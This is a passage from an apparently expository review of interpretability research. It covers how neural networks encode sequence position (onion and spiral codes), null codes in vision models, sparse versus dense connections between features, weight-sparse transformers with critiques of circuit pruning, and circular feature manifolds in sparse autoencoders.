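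The onion format needs only 30 directions, while a code with a separate direction for each combination of 30 tokens and nine positions needs 270 (the paper gives 300). However, the network can't read the fifth token directly from an onion, and later tokens have very small magnitudes. In the toy model, the ninth token's magnitude is 0.07% of the first's. The trained networks still worked with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many coordinates carry the same information.

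### Phonemes and the spiral account

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) tests the onion account on English words, a more ordinary kind of sequence than random tokens. It uses a recurrent network that repeats words phoneme by phoneme. The network has LSTM units, an older relative of the GRU, and had learned the 30,000 most frequent words.

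Each phoneme's contribution was measured as the change in the network's state when it reads the phoneme, $\Delta z_i = z_i - z_{i-1}$. The length of this change was greatest for the first phoneme and fell with position, as the onion account predicts. In untrained networks the length was constant across positions, so the trained network had learned to make later contributions smaller. But the direction of a phoneme's contribution also changed, with similar directions at neighbouring positions and close to perpendicular ones at distant positions. In a pure onion, the direction would be nearly the same at every position.

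Surrounding phonemes could also have caused that change, so Momeni and colleagues then used edits that depend only on the position and the two phonemes involved. They compared the onion formula with a "spiral" formula, in which the scale shrinks steadily with position. The spiral formula also groups the scale factors into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position, so each coordinate's factor oscillates as it shrinks and can change sign. The direction of a phoneme's contribution therefore changes with position, although this isn't a rigid rotation of the phoneme's own vector.

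The table gives the percentage of edits after which the network produced exactly the intended word.

| Edit | Onion | Spiral | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word to made-up word | 63.1 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Made-up word to real word | 90.1 | 92.7 | 10.2 | 22.7 |
| Real word to real word | 99.4 | 99.6 | 56.8 | 70.4 |

For made-up words, the onion and spiral edits were about equally accurate at the first few positions. From the fourth position onward, the onion edit became much less accurate, while the spiral edit declined only gradually. This pattern makes sense if shrinkage alone leaves late positions with nearly the same scale, because a second signal would then be most useful there.

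The spiral formula has fewer parameters than the onion formula, so extra parameters don't explain the advantage. Adding the rotation to steady shrinkage raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the onion formula lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%, possibly because that formula already allows some change of direction.

The evidence for a turning direction is good, but the shape of the spiral is less certain. A formula with an independent scale for each position reached 77%, and a compressed version of it reached 78%, so the spiral misses some of the structure. For edits between two real words, the onion and spiral methods were practically indistinguishable. Some failures on made-up words also occurred because those words were unlike the ones used in training. When Momeni and colleagues excluded words containing three-phoneme sequences absent from the training words, the spiral edit's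 accuracy rose from 72% to 87%. All these results come from one trained network.

Research on simpler networks suggests why a spiral might arise. A linear recurrent network multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step. If that matrix shrinks the state by a fifth and rotates it by 60°, an item of length 1 will have length 0.8 at 60° after one step and 0.64 at 120° after two. In *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) studied networks that have to output each input after a delay. As Shi and colleagues describe the results, it helps to keep items on the side opposite the readout direction, where a ReLU can block them, until each is due. Trained linear networks approximate this with a spiral. However, only about 8% to 54% of the trained models, depending on the experiment, had the geometries the researchers analyzed.

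Momeni and colleagues also looked for the pattern in recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of people listening to sentences. The response changed less from one phoneme to the next later in a word (a rank correlation of −0.38 over 1,110 phonemes). This decline also appeared among phonemes of similar predictability, so the fact that later phonemes are easier to predict doesn't fully explain it. The data contained too few repetitions to test for rotation, and a correlation can't show that the brain reads position from the size of the response.

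### Consequences for the linear representation hypothesis

The weak version of the claim that features are linear directions is that some features are, and the strong version is that all of them are. Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the strong version, but whether it is one depends on what "linear" means. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives two conditions for linearity: features combine by addition, and scaling a feature's vector changes the feature's intensity. Neither condition specifies how many dimensions a feature occupies.

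An onion meets the first condition, since the state is a sum of token vectors. It fails the second, because multiplying A's vector by 0.1 gives an A in a later position instead of a weaker A. Treating "A first" and "A second" as two features, each with its own vector, would make the code an extreme case of superposition, because the two vectors would have exactly the same direction and no readout that relies on direction could tell them apart.

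A sparse autoencoder trained on the two-item code could learn a latent for A with the values 1.1, 1, 0.1 and 0 for the four sequences in the first table. Each value identifies one sequence, but someone who labelled the latent from its strongest activations would conclude that it means "the first item is A" and might dismiss 0.1 as noise. The previous section described ranges of values within a neuron as a possible format for concepts. In an onion, the values do have separate meanings, and the network's readout uses them.

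The weak version still holds, and most work on superposition needs only that version. As Shi and colleagues point out, a claim that particular features have overlapping directions doesn't require every feature in the network to be linear. But a method that assumes features are directions may not reveal where that assumption fails. Anthropic's update says that if representations turned out not to be linear in its sense, it would be "back to the drawing board" on questions such as how to interpret weights.

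Neither the repeat-task study nor the phoneme study tested a transformer, so neither provides direct evidence that large language models use onions or spirals. A transformer has less need for them, because it can retrieve earlier tokens through attention and doesn't have to pack a whole sequence into one vector. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onions could occur there anyway, since a language model has to fit very many features into a relatively small residual stream. A transformer's normalisation steps wouldn't prevent this. Dividing (1, 0.1) by its length scales both coordinates equally, so the second item is still a tenth the size of the first.

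### Null codes in vision models

In some image networks, a vector's length distinguishes one kind of representation from another. In *A sparse null code emerges in deep neural networks*, Robinson, Drenkow and colleagues (2024) found a repeated activation pattern that seems to mark parts of an image with little information about the main object. They examined one modern convolutional network and three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each.

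Robinson and colleagues calculated kurtosis across the coordinates of each vector, as in the earlier test of the residual stream. The vectors formed two groups. Most had moderate kurtosis, but some had a few very large coordinates and values near zero elsewhere. In ViT-CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions, the vectors with the highest kurtosis were also the longest. They appeared abruptly at an intermediate layer and stayed at the same image patches in later layers, mostly in backgrounds and uniform textures.

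The sparse vectors were also nearly identical. Robinson and colleagues took ViT-CLIP's sparsest vector for each of 500 images, and the average correlation between pairs was 0.996. They call this pattern a null code because it appeared whatever the background contained, whereas a detector for grass or sky would respond to particular kinds of background.

They propose that a null code works through layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a vector has 99 coordinates with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one more that is either 0 or 50. If that last coordinate is 0, a feature with the value 3 stays at about 3 after normalisation. If it is 50, the standard deviation of the whole vector is about 5, and the same feature falls to about 0.5. A null code could therefore shrink every other feature at a patch without the network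 suppressing each one separately. Sun and colleagues' nullspace latents appear to make a language model's predictions less certain in a similar way, through normalisation.

Null codes, unlike onions, are compatible with linear features. All the null vectors in a network point in almost the same direction. In most layers after they emerge, that direction is close to the direction of greatest variance, so a search for directions would find it easily. Length and kurtosis are useful because they locate the code without labels. The name "null code" is an interpretation, since the researchers identified the uninformative regions by eye and report no experiment that removes the code to see whether classification suffers. They also leave open whether the code is related to the outlier coordinates in language models.

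## Sparse and dense connections between features

Activation density, value ranges and vector length describe activations, but the weights also contain evidence about format because they determine what each unit or feature depends on. Connectivity sparsity is the degree to which each unit or feature depends on only a few in the previous layer. A network can have dense connections between its neurons but sparse connections between its features.

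### Two ways to count connections

A connection between neurons is a single weight. Suppose two units feed two others through the matrix

$$W = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

All four weights are nonzero, so each input neuron is connected to both output neurons, the densest connection possible. Each output is the average of the two inputs, so (3, 1) and (4, 0) both become (2, 2).

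Now suppose the network's features are the directions $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $Wu = u$ and $Wv = 0$, so the only connection between features is from $u$ to itself. In general, if an input feature has direction $d$ and the next layer reads an output feature along direction $r$, the strength of the connection between them is $r^TWd$.

Connections can also be sparse between neurons but dense between features. A matrix whose only nonzero weight is a 1 in the top left corner has one connection between neurons, but it connects each of $u$ and $v$ to itself and to the other, always with strength ½.

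Sparse connections between directions are evidence about format only if there is an independent reason to treat the directions as features, such as each being active on few inputs. Otherwise, a researcher can simply choose directions that make the connections sparse. For example, the singular value decomposition gives perpendicular input and output directions for any matrix, even one of random numbers, such that each input direction affects at most one output direction.

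Superposition makes the count harder to interpret. Suppose a layer represents five features as the pentagon described earlier, and the next layer copies the two dimensions and reads them along the same five arrows. The intended computation has five connections, one from each feature to itself. The formula gives 25 nonzero connections. Each feature has a weight of 1 to itself, about 0.31 to each neighbour and about −0.81 to each of the other two. Researchers call the 20 unintended connections interference weights. Some are almost as strong as the intended ones, so the weights alone don't show which connections matter.

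### Feature channel coding

Researchers have read the connections between features directly from the dense weights of small networks that compute logical formulas. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose that such networks use feature channel coding, in which the network combines two inputs by giving both positive weights on the same set of neurons. That set is the code for the combination, and each neuron in it carries out the whole computation.

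Their simplest example computes "$x_3$ and $x_6$", where every input is 0 or 1. The code consists of neurons 4 and 10. Both inputs have a weight of 1 to these two neurons and 0 to all others, and each neuron has a bias of −1. Both neurons therefore output

$$\text{ReLU}(x_3 + x_6 - 1)$$

which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. In the weight matrix, where each column holds one input's weights, the code appears as two identical columns. Other pairs have their own codes, which may share neurons with each other. Larger codes reduce the resulting noise because each shared neuron then matters less.

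Adler and colleagues designed this network by hand, so they also tested whether training produces similar codes. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output to detect whether both members of any of eight pairs were on. The raw weight matrix looked patternless. They then placed the paired columns next to each other and kept only the neurons with positive weights to the output. In each of these rows, the two members of every pair had nearly identical weights. The neurons with positive weights from a pair form its code:

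| Pair | Neurons in the code |
|---|---|
| $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| $x_9$ and $x_{13}$ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| $x_5$ and $x_{12}$ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

These neurons had clearly negative biases, so one input alone was usually too weak to activate them. Neuron 4 responded to four pairs, so its activation alone couldn't distinguish between them. If $x_3$ and $x_4$, which are not one of the eight pairs, are both on, their codes overlap only in neurons 0 and 4, whereas the codes for $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ overlap in six neurons. Neurons with negative weights to the output cancel much of this false signal. They tend to have weights of opposite sign for the two members of a true pair, so they respond when one member is on without the other.

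Sorting the columns requires knowing the formula, but a simple algorithm can recover the formula from the first-layer weights. It takes the absolute values of the weights and pairs each input with the input whose column correlates most strongly with its own. When the network had enough training data to generalise well, the algorithm recovered nearly all the pairs. However, it assumes that the formula consists of pairs, and the networks had only one hidden layer.

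Eight of the 16 neurons could have handled one pair each, with no overlap. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent settles on overlapping codes because there are far more of them than non-overlapping ones. This remains a hypothesis, but the example shows that neurons can be polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons to separate its features. In a related experiment with four-variable clauses and hidden layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons, errors on the training data began to accumulate when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden neurons.

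### A dense circuit for sparse inputs

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) studied a task that seems to favour sparse connections even more strongly. In the Universal-AND problem, a network receives $m$ on/off inputs, only a few of which are on, and must report whether both inputs in each pair are on. The standard experiment used 100 inputs, with exactly three on at a time. The 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, but the network had only 1,000 ReLU neurons, followed by a linear readout.

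Each answer depends on just two inputs. Hänni and colleagues had earlier described a theoretical solution with sparse weights, in which each neuron uses only a small share of the inputs. In the trained networks, every neuron instead used every input and contributed to every answer.

The first-layer weights had only two values, one positive and one negative, in an apparently random arrangement. Representative values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes according to the signs of their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, they produce these outputs:

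| Class of neuron | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both weights positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1: only the first weight positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: only the second weight positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: both weights negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row gives the correct answer. A third active input adds 0.1 to some neurons and subtracts 0.25 from others, but the readout averages over many neurons in each class, so most of this noise cancels. A different pair of inputs divides the same 1,000 neurons into classes differently, so the network can reuse all of them.

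Newgas argues that the dense solution performs better because it averages over more neurons. By his approximate calculation, the variance of its error grows like $s^2/d$, where $s$ is the number of active inputs and $d$ the number of neurons. The sparse solution's variance grows like $s/(\sqrt{d}\,\log^2 m)$, which is larger when $d$ is large enough compared with $s$ and $m$. These formulas describe very large networks, so they are a poor guide to the experiment. With 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and natural logarithms, the theoretical sparse solution would still have nonzero weights for about 67% of connections.

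He also suggests that weight decay favours spreading a computation over many neurons. This is less convincing for ReLU units, since the earlier comparison of coding schemes showed that one unit can replace many identical ones without increasing the sum of squared weights. Whether or not either explanation is right, the experiments found that networks still learned the dense solution when they had enough neurons to give each pair its own.

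The two-valued weights are probably specific to the toy task. When Newgas fixed the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout followed a similar pattern, and using two values improved the loss only by a constant factor. With ten or more active inputs, training found worse solutions, particularly in narrow networks. These networks show that sparse features do not imply sparse connections, since their weights are dense even though the inputs are sparse and every answer depends on two of them.

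### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

In a language model, researchers have to find the features before they can count the connections between them. One option is to train one SAE on the input of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and another on its output, then check which input latents affect which output latents. Ordinary SAEs are trained to make activity sparse, but not to make these connections sparse. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAEs that are trained to do both.

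The method has four steps:

1. Train two SAEs together, one on the MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$. Each keeps only its $k$ largest latents for each token, with $k = 32$ in most experiments.
2. Turn the active input latents back into an activation vector, pass it through the MLP, and convert the result into output latents.
3. Calculate how much each output latent $i$ would change after a tiny change in each input latent $j$. This derivative is $J_{ij}$, and the table of all of them is the Jacobian matrix.
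4. Add the absolute values of the derivatives to the training loss.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat x) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix $W$ from the start of this section shows how the penalty influences the choice of directions. If the latents are the original axes, $W$ has four derivatives of ½, which sum to 2. If they are $u$ and $v$, it has a single derivative of 1, so the sum is 1. The sum of squared derivatives is 1 in both cases, so penalizing it instead would not affect the choice between them.

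The SAEs can't just use the directions of a singular value decomposition, because they also have to reconstruct each activation vector from only 32 latents. This requirement is some independent reason to treat the SAEs' directions as features.

With about 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has around a billion entries for every token. Farnik and colleagues made the calculation practical by deriving an efficient formula for only the 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries for active latents. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on a small model took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one standard SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two.

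#### Sparsity and its cost

"Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders" tests Jacobian SAEs on language models from the Pythia family with 70 to 410 million parameters. Derivatives almost never become exactly zero, so the paper counts how many exceed various thresholds. Jacobian SAEs had far fewer large derivatives than standard SAEs.

The loss of accuracy depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at about 0.5 in the 410-million-parameter model, the connections were much sparser than with standard SAEs, and replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions harmed its predictions only slightly more. In a smaller model, reconstruction and prediction both deteriorated when $\lambda$ exceeded 1, almost entirely because of the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues don't explain why the output SAE was so much more affected. Automated interpretability scores were about the same for both methods.

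A derivative describes only small changes, so an input latent with a derivative near zero could still have a large effect when it switches off. To check this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from input latents, whose median value was 2.5. In 97.7% of cases, the output latent changed by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted. This makes the derivatives a good measure of the connections within one MLP. The penalty also made more of the relationships linear, so some of this linearity comes from the choice of latents.

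#### Randomly re-initialised transformers

The most informative experiment compared trained transformers with copies whose weights were reset to random values. With both kinds of SAE, the Jacobian was sparser for the trained transformers. The penalty also helped much more in the trained transformers than in the random ones. If the sparse connections came only from the flexibility of the SAEs, the penalty should have helped about equally in both.

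This control is especially useful because, as Farnik and colleagues note, earlier work had found that standard SAEs receive similar interpretability scores on trained and random transformers. Connectivity sparsity therefore reflects an effect of training that those scores don't capture. For standard SAEs, the difference in connectivity between trained and random transformers was fairly small, so latents chosen only for sparse activity may be poorly suited to describing a computation.

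An output latent can have few connections on each token but many overall, because it might depend on three input latents in one sentence and three others in the next. The method also covers only one MLP at a time, and the original version handles an older MLP design without the gates that most recent models use. *SCALAR* (2025) extends the calculation to include the skip connection around the MLP by adding the Jacobians of the two paths.

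### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network so that its neurons have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

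Each neuron in such a model can read from only a few channels, or coordinates, of the residual stream and write to only a few. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training favors keeping each concept in one place. The models' activations were also limited, with about a quarter nonzero at most points, so weight sparsity wasn't the only constraint. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that limiting MLP activity can by itself produce compact circuits and neurons with single meanings.

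#### Isolating a circuit

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They treated each neuron, each attention channel, and each residual stream read or write as a node, and each nonzero weight between nodes as an edge.

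For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every node to minimize a combination of the model's error on the task and the size of the circuit. This removed nodes that reduced the error too little to justify a larger circuit. They removed a node by fixing it at its average activation over the training data, which is called mean ablation. They continued until they had the smallest circuit that reached a chosen level of error.

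At any given level of error, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Replacing everything outside a circuit with averages preserved performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely reduced performance. The circuit was therefore necessary for the task and, under this kind of ablation, sufficient for it.

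The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections serve other purposes.

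The circuit for closing lists gives stronger evidence because researchers used it to predict errors on new inputs. The model has to output one bracket after a flat list and two after a nested one. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens and outputs two brackets if the average is high. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long nested list should dilute the average, and that a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise it. Both changes caused the expected errors. The circuit also stores nesting depth in the strength of one channel, which means sparse connections don't require on/off signals.

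Sparser weights also led to higher kurtosis in the residual stream. The choice of optimiser is known to affect kurtosis, but these models all used the same one, so that effect can't easily explain the trend. Sparse weights therefore seem to encourage sparse activity. The reverse need not hold, since the Universal-AND networks have sparse activity without sparse weights.

#### Capability and compute

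At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider without increasing the number of nonzero weights improved both. However, Gao and colleagues could not preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both scale and computation as unsolved problems.

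### Doubts about the pruned circuits

A small circuit that performs the task may still differ from the one the full model uses. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks involving pronouns. On a third task, predicting question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

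Drori then tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes achieved more than 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. There was no reason for the model to have learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning procedure must have created the behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove.

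Pruning could also change what a node responded to. One node responded to male names in the original model, but after pruning it responded to female names, with the opposite sign. In another test, Drori isolated circuits by pruning the model 100 times on sentences in which two people had different genders, and kept the 77 runs with low error. Many of these circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences.

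Normalisation contributes to the problem. A circuit that writes only a weak signal for the correct word can still predict it, because the final normalisation step amplifies the signal that remains after the other nodes are removed. When Drori fixed the scale to its value in the original model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same error. Fixing the scale improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another.

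These results cast more doubt on the pruning procedure than on sparse training. Drori also set removed nodes to zero rather than to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, though he thinks averages might have been more faithful. The 16-fold difference is therefore good evidence that small circuits are easier to find in sparse models, but it is less certain that the circuits those models actually use are 16 times smaller. The evidence for the list-closing circuit is stronger because the researchers checked the circuit's predictions against the complete model.

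#### The meaning of single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a different test that doesn't require choosing a task. They removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

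They scored each rule by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only where the rule applied. If removal raises the model's loss by 0.0004 and restoring the weight at those places leaves an increase of 0.00004, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. A successful rule had to account for at least 75% of the effect and apply to no more than half of all tokens. Restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The strictest test required a rule to succeed reliably on ten new samples of text.

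| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

All the percentages refer to nonzero weights. Drori's two models are the cleanest comparison because they share the same architecture and training data. The drop from 13.2% to 1.5% in the dense model also shows how easily a plausible rule can fit the text it was based on.

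Sparse training makes a random nonzero weight more likely to have a simple rule, but the dense model may still contain more such weights in total. Drori's sparse model has about 2% as many nonzero weights as the dense model. If that share also holds in the MLPs, the 9.6% of nonzero weights with simple rules are about 0.2% of all the MLP weight positions, compared with 1.5% in the dense model.

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and they can refer only to nearby tokens. They still give more detail than a neuron's label. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate rules for categories such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

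### Relevance to ordinary models

The Universal-AND experiments give good reason to doubt that circuits in weight-sparse models resemble those in ordinary ones. Unconstrained training tended to produce a dense solution even when the network was large enough for a sparse one. Forcing the weights to be sparse would rule that solution out, so the network would have to compute the same answers differently.

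Language models trained without a sparsity constraint have sparser circuits than many researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how one such model, Llama 3.1 8B, matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons, with a neuron counted separately at each position in the sentence, accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

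Earlier studies found much larger circuits partly because they measured the MLP's output, where no activation function favours particular axes. Measuring the neurons directly after the activation function made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAE latents. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by estimated influence, without training the circuit to perform the task. That should make the problem Drori found less likely but doesn't rule it out.

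Circuits can also become sparser during ordinary training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied the same kind of grammatical task and found that, after models had learned it, they needed fewer and fewer neurons to perform it at the same accuracy. The number levelled off about halfway through training.

A densely wired network can still have a small circuit for one task. In the simplified version of Newgas's network, a particular pair of inputs divides the neurons into classes A, B1, B2 and C in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Sixteen neurons in those proportions, with their original readout weights, output 0.016 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, as long as all other inputs are off. The complete network outputs 1 and 0. If a later normalisation step restored the scale, pruning on this narrow task could leave only 16 neurons, even though all 1,000 contribute to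 every answer in the complete network. So Arora and colleagues' result shows that a few neurons can control one behaviour, but not that each neuron has only a few important connections.

Attention may be easier to simplify than MLPs. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that cut the attention connections in existing models of up to 7 billion parameters to about 0.4% of their original number without increasing the loss. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer edges. Most of the original attention connections were evidently unnecessary for predicting text, but the original models may still have used them, since a network can reach the same loss in more than one way.

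The most direct evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment with Python's `while` and `return` statements had a weaker effect.

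These experiments suggest that a sparse model can help locate a feature in a dense one. They provide less evidence about the connections between features, because the researchers trained the sparse model to match the dense model's activations and outputs, and two networks can compute similar activations in different ways. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. For now, a circuit in a weight-sparse model is best treated as a hypothesis about a dense model. Researchers can test it by changing the corresponding features in the dense model and checking whether the predicted errors appear.

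## Features that lie on curves and in small subspaces

Counting the connections between features requires a list of features, and the usual methods for producing that list treat each feature as a single direction. Some features, such as the days of the week, don't fit on a single direction. If a network placed the days along a line from Monday to Sunday, Sunday and Monday would be far apart even though they are consecutive. On a circle, each day is about 51.4° from the next, so all neighbours are equally close. Moving forward one day is the same rotation from any day, and a single weight matrix can perform it.

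A circle takes up two dimensions. With Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, so a network needs the second to distinguish them.

Engels and colleagues reported such a circle in language models in 2024. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found it in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 420 sentences that each gave a time and a day. They also found a helix for years, a curved surface for colours, and lines for temperature and age. They call these shapes manifolds. Moving an activation vector step by step along one of the shapes changed the model's predictions smoothly, for example from "freezing" to "burning", so position on the shape affects the output. But most of the sentence sets came from templates in which little besides the concept varied,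 and it is unclear how well the same shapes would stand out in ordinary text.

### How single directions cover a circle

A standard SAE latent can't have a negative value, so two perpendicular latents can reach only a quarter of a circle centred on zero. Three latents spaced 120° apart can reach all of it. The point on the circle halfway between two of them is the sum of their directions, so both latents have the value 1 there. A fourth latent pointing at that point could represent it alone with a value of 1. This would halve the total activity, which SAE training often penalises.

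Restricting the number of active latents has a similar effect. If only one latent can be active at a time and the latents are evenly spaced, the largest reconstruction error on a circle of radius 1 is 0.87 with three latents, 0.43 with seven and 0.16 with 20. A large dictionary can therefore reduce this error by having a separate latent for each short stretch of the circle. One latent may then mean "Monday" and another "Tuesday", but neither shows that the days form a circle.

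Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which latents can represent a shape:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the shape, and the whole group is active at every point.
- Shattering: each latent is active on its own stretch, with little overlap.
- Dilution: several latents are active at each point, in groups that overlap and change along the shape. The total number of latents is much larger than the number of dimensions.

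The number of latents needed to capture a shape depends on the dimension of the subspace it spans, not on how many ways a point can move along it. A circle and a helix each have one degree of freedom, but a circle spans two dimensions and a helix three.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that good reconstruction leads to capture under certain conditions. One condition is that the cosine between any two dictionary directions has an absolute value below $1/(2k-1)$, where $k$ is the subspace's dimension. For a circle, $k=2$ and the limit is ⅓. A dictionary with one latent for each day breaks this condition, because neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised one, so it doesn't show that ordinary SAE training will produce capture.

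They then tested SAEs on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. Each input was the sum of points from four shapes. The SAEs had 512 latents and kept the $k$ largest for each input, with $k$ between 3 and 25. According to the paper, capture was best near $k = 4$, while smaller values led to shattering and larger ones to dilution. This optimum is puzzling because the shapes have about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four at once should take around ten active latents. The groups of latents that were active together were also clearest for $k$ between about 8 and 16. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a best range exists than of where it is.

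### Signatures of a group of latents

If many latents share one shape, researchers need to find out which ones belong together. Comparing their directions doesn't work well. If the seven days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle, latents for Monday and Tuesday would have a cosine of 0.62, but latents for Monday and Thursday would have one of −0.90. Two latents that capture the plane of the circle might be perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, just like two unrelated latents.

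Co-activation, or how often two latents are active on the same inputs, is more informative. But a latent that is active almost everywhere co-occurs with all the others, and two latents can also co-occur because both depend on a third. To separate these effects, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For each input, $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern is

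$$p(s) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\right)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures whether latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, given the state of all the others. If two latents co-occur only because both follow a third, their coupling should be close to zero.

| Representation of the shape | Size of the group | Couplings within the group |
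|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the number of dimensions | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Much larger | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Much larger | Mixed |

Negative couplings alone are weak evidence of a curve. Latents for French and German text would rarely be active together whether or not the model arranges languages along a curve. The method therefore also checks whether a candidate group's activity is concentrated in a few dimensions.

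Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (the probability that one latent is active when another is) separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosines between directions and correlations between activation strengths failed to separate them. The test was small, and the researchers had selected its nine latents using the known labels. The results also give little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler co-activation measure.

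### Dilution in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B. None of them captured the shapes compactly. On average, adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape until the number of latents was well above the shape's number of dimensions. The SAEs had preserved the shapes but spread each one over many latents.

A latent can cover several separate parts of a curve. On the helix of years, some latents followed the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others followed the decade. Goodfire's blog post *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature curve and one for extreme heat at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the two latents lie on the same scale.

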